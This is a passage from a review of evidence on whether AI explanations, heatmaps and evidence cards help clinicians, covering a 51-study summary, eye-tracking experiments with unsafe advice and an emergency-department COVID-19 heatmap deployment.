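In the retinal study, explanations raised clinicians' trust when the AI output matched expert opinion. In complex cases where the output was wrong, explanations lowered experienced clinicians' trust, as good explanations should, but had mixed effects on less experienced clinicians. The clinicians rated their trust in interviews, with ten or fewer participants from each profession. A clinician who reports less trust in an output may still follow it.

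### Ratings across 51 studies

Favourable ratings are common in this field. Ud Din and colleagues sorted the results of their 51 studies by what each had explicitly measured.

| Measure | Tests | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
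| Protection from AI mistakes | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Explanations raised trust in 24 of 33 tests but protected clinicians from AI mistakes in only two of six. Six tests are too few to estimate how often explanations protect clinicians in this way.

The table counts a rise in trust as positive even if clinicians also came to trust wrong predictions more. The row for diagnostic decisions is also too favourable, because it counts the neurosurgery experiment, where the heatmap added almost nothing, as a success.

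Small samples add to the uncertainty. The 51 studies involved 861 clinicians in total, but 33 of the studies had ten or fewer each. If eight of ten clinicians say they trust an explanation, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such clinicians who would say the same runs from about 44% to 97%. More participants would narrow that range, but researchers would still be measuring opinions. In 21 of the 51 studies, researchers only had specialists inspect the explanations or fill in questionnaires, without measuring any effect on diagnosis.

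### Where clinicians look when the advice is wrong

Eye-tracking doesn't depend on clinicians' own accounts. The most detailed eye-tracking study comes from intensive care and concerns prescribing, not diagnosis. Physicians in a simulated ward examined a mannequin representing a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw a recommendation with four explanations and could change their doses. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves but presented them as coming from an AI, and they made the advice dangerous for two of the six patients.

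*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of all 38 physicians. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analyses the gaze of the 19 whose eyes the tracking glasses could follow. It counts fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot.

| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
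|---|---|---|
| Physicians would stop the advice if a machine were about to carry it out | 29% | 83% |
| Average fixations on the AI screen | 704 | 962 |
| Average fixations on an explanation | 75 | 94 |

Physicians looked at the AI screen 37% more when the advice was unsafe. Nagendran and colleagues attribute almost all of this increase to attention to the recommendation itself, and conclude that the explanations did not appear to protect physicians from bad advice. However, fixations on the explanations also rose by about 25%. This rise was not statistically significant, but the researchers acknowledge that they had too few participants to detect a difference. The published averages and intervals are compatible with anything from a small fall to a rise of more than half.

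The number of fixations had no clear relation to the weight of advice, whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe. Physicians also did not look longer at the explanations they later rated as more useful. Gaze is ambiguous evidence, since a physician may stare at an explanation because they are checking it, can't understand it or find it convincing.

The experiment also gave explanations little chance to help. Each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so physicians could hardly tell which it was by reading them closely. The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, and most physicians could reject them from the dose alone.

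This may also be why physicians did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice. The radiologists in Thailand said they would return to the X-ray after a surprising AI finding. A physician who has just examined a patient with high blood pressure doesn't need to check again before rejecting a large dose of a drug that raises blood pressure, but a radiologist can't rule out a small nodule they never noticed without looking at the X-ray again.

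Physicians could also ask for a second opinion from a senior colleague, an option most reader studies don't offer. The share who wanted one was 40% before they saw any advice and 57% after unsafe advice. Counting these requests, physicians stopped or referred 92% of the unsafe recommendations. Reader studies that force a clinician to choose a diagnosis may therefore overstate the harm from wrong output in hospitals where a colleague is available.

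*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested an explanation designed to make people look back at the image. Fifty-six medical students and doctors judged whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs, with AI advice that was wrong on six. Half of the participants could open an "evidence card", which told them where to look and what to look for, such as a blunted angle at the bottom of the lung. The card contained no heatmap or confidence figure.

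When the advice was wrong, participants with the card moved their gaze between the advice and the X-ray more often, and looked at the X-ray for longer, than those without it. An exploratory analysis suggested that they were also less likely to adopt wrong advice without checking. Both groups saw the same images, so differences in image difficulty can't explain why the groups differed. However, the card told people where to look, so they may have followed that instruction without noticing the AI's mistake. Accuracy would be a stronger test, but Han and colleagues chose gaze as their main outcome.

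Chanda and colleagues also recorded gaze in their melanoma study, using webcams for 50 dermatologists and a more precise tracker for another 25. The explanations always came in the second round, so gaze could have changed because the dermatologists were familiar with the images or had more to read. None of these eye-tracking studies shows that clinicians who look longer at an explanation are more likely to override wrong advice.

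### Heatmaps in an emergency department

In spring 2020, two emergency departments in Southern California began showing physicians AI heatmaps of chest X-rays to help them recognize COVID-19 pneumonia. Ud Din and colleagues cite this deployment as evidence that heatmaps don't change diagnoses in real practice. They say 45 physicians saw AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps and did not change their decisions.

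In *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia*, Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020) asked 45 physicians three short questions about 202 X-rays. In 41 responses (20%), physicians said the AI heatmap had contributed to their decisions. Twelve of these mentioned the treatment plan, 11 further tests, 11 the length of the patient's stay in the department and six the final diagnosis. The study did not compare diagnoses before and after physicians saw the heatmap, so it doesn't establish whether the heatmap changed them.

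The heatmap also showed the prediction itself, rather than a Grad-CAM explanation of it. It coloured each point of the X-ray by the probability that the lung there had filled with fluid or other material. The software could have displayed a number, but the researchers left it out so that physicians would judge the map together with the patient's symptoms. The deployment therefore can't show what a heatmap adds to a prediction.

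Physicians mentioned the final diagnosis in only 3% of responses, but the display may not be the reason. When a heatmap matches the physician's own reading, the physician has nothing to change. If the two matched on 80% of X-rays, for example, influencing 20% of decisions could mean influencing every one where they differed. The heatmap could also affect a diagnosis indirectly. Several physicians said it had led them to order a COVID-19 test, and some of those tests came back positive. A physician might then credit the test rather than the heatmap for the diagnosis.

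Practical obstacles may have reduced its influence too. The software took an average of four minutes to produce a heatmap, in a setting where physicians read X-rays quickly. Each map was labeled "for investigational use only". The network had been correct about 82% of the time in earlier testing, and it was trained on images collected before COVID-19. Physicians therefore had good reasons to rely more on the patient's symptoms and laboratory results.

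The survey covered only about 11% of the X-rays that the software analysed, and physicians were free to decline, so those who answered may have been unusually enthusiastic or unusually critical. They may also have misjudged what influenced their decisions, since a heatmap can affect a physician's decision without the physician realising it. The survey had no comparison group, so we can't tell what the same physicians would have done with a number, a box or no AI.

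Ud Din and colleagues found only four deployments with real or nearly real patients among the 51 studies they reviewed. In one, software that grades narrowing of the neck arteries on ultrasound was associated with better diagnoses at three centres. In another, 46 clinicians at six hospitals used software for fetal ultrasound and rated its outlines of the anatomy useful in 72.4% of cases, a figure that also reflects opinion. The review does not describe any hospital that replaced one display with another and measured the effect.

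A before-and-after comparison could give the wrong answer. The radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study were rejecting far fewer AI findings by the second year. If a new display had been introduced in between, researchers might have credited it with the change. Randomly assigning patients to one display or the other during the same months would separate the effect of the display from such changes over time.
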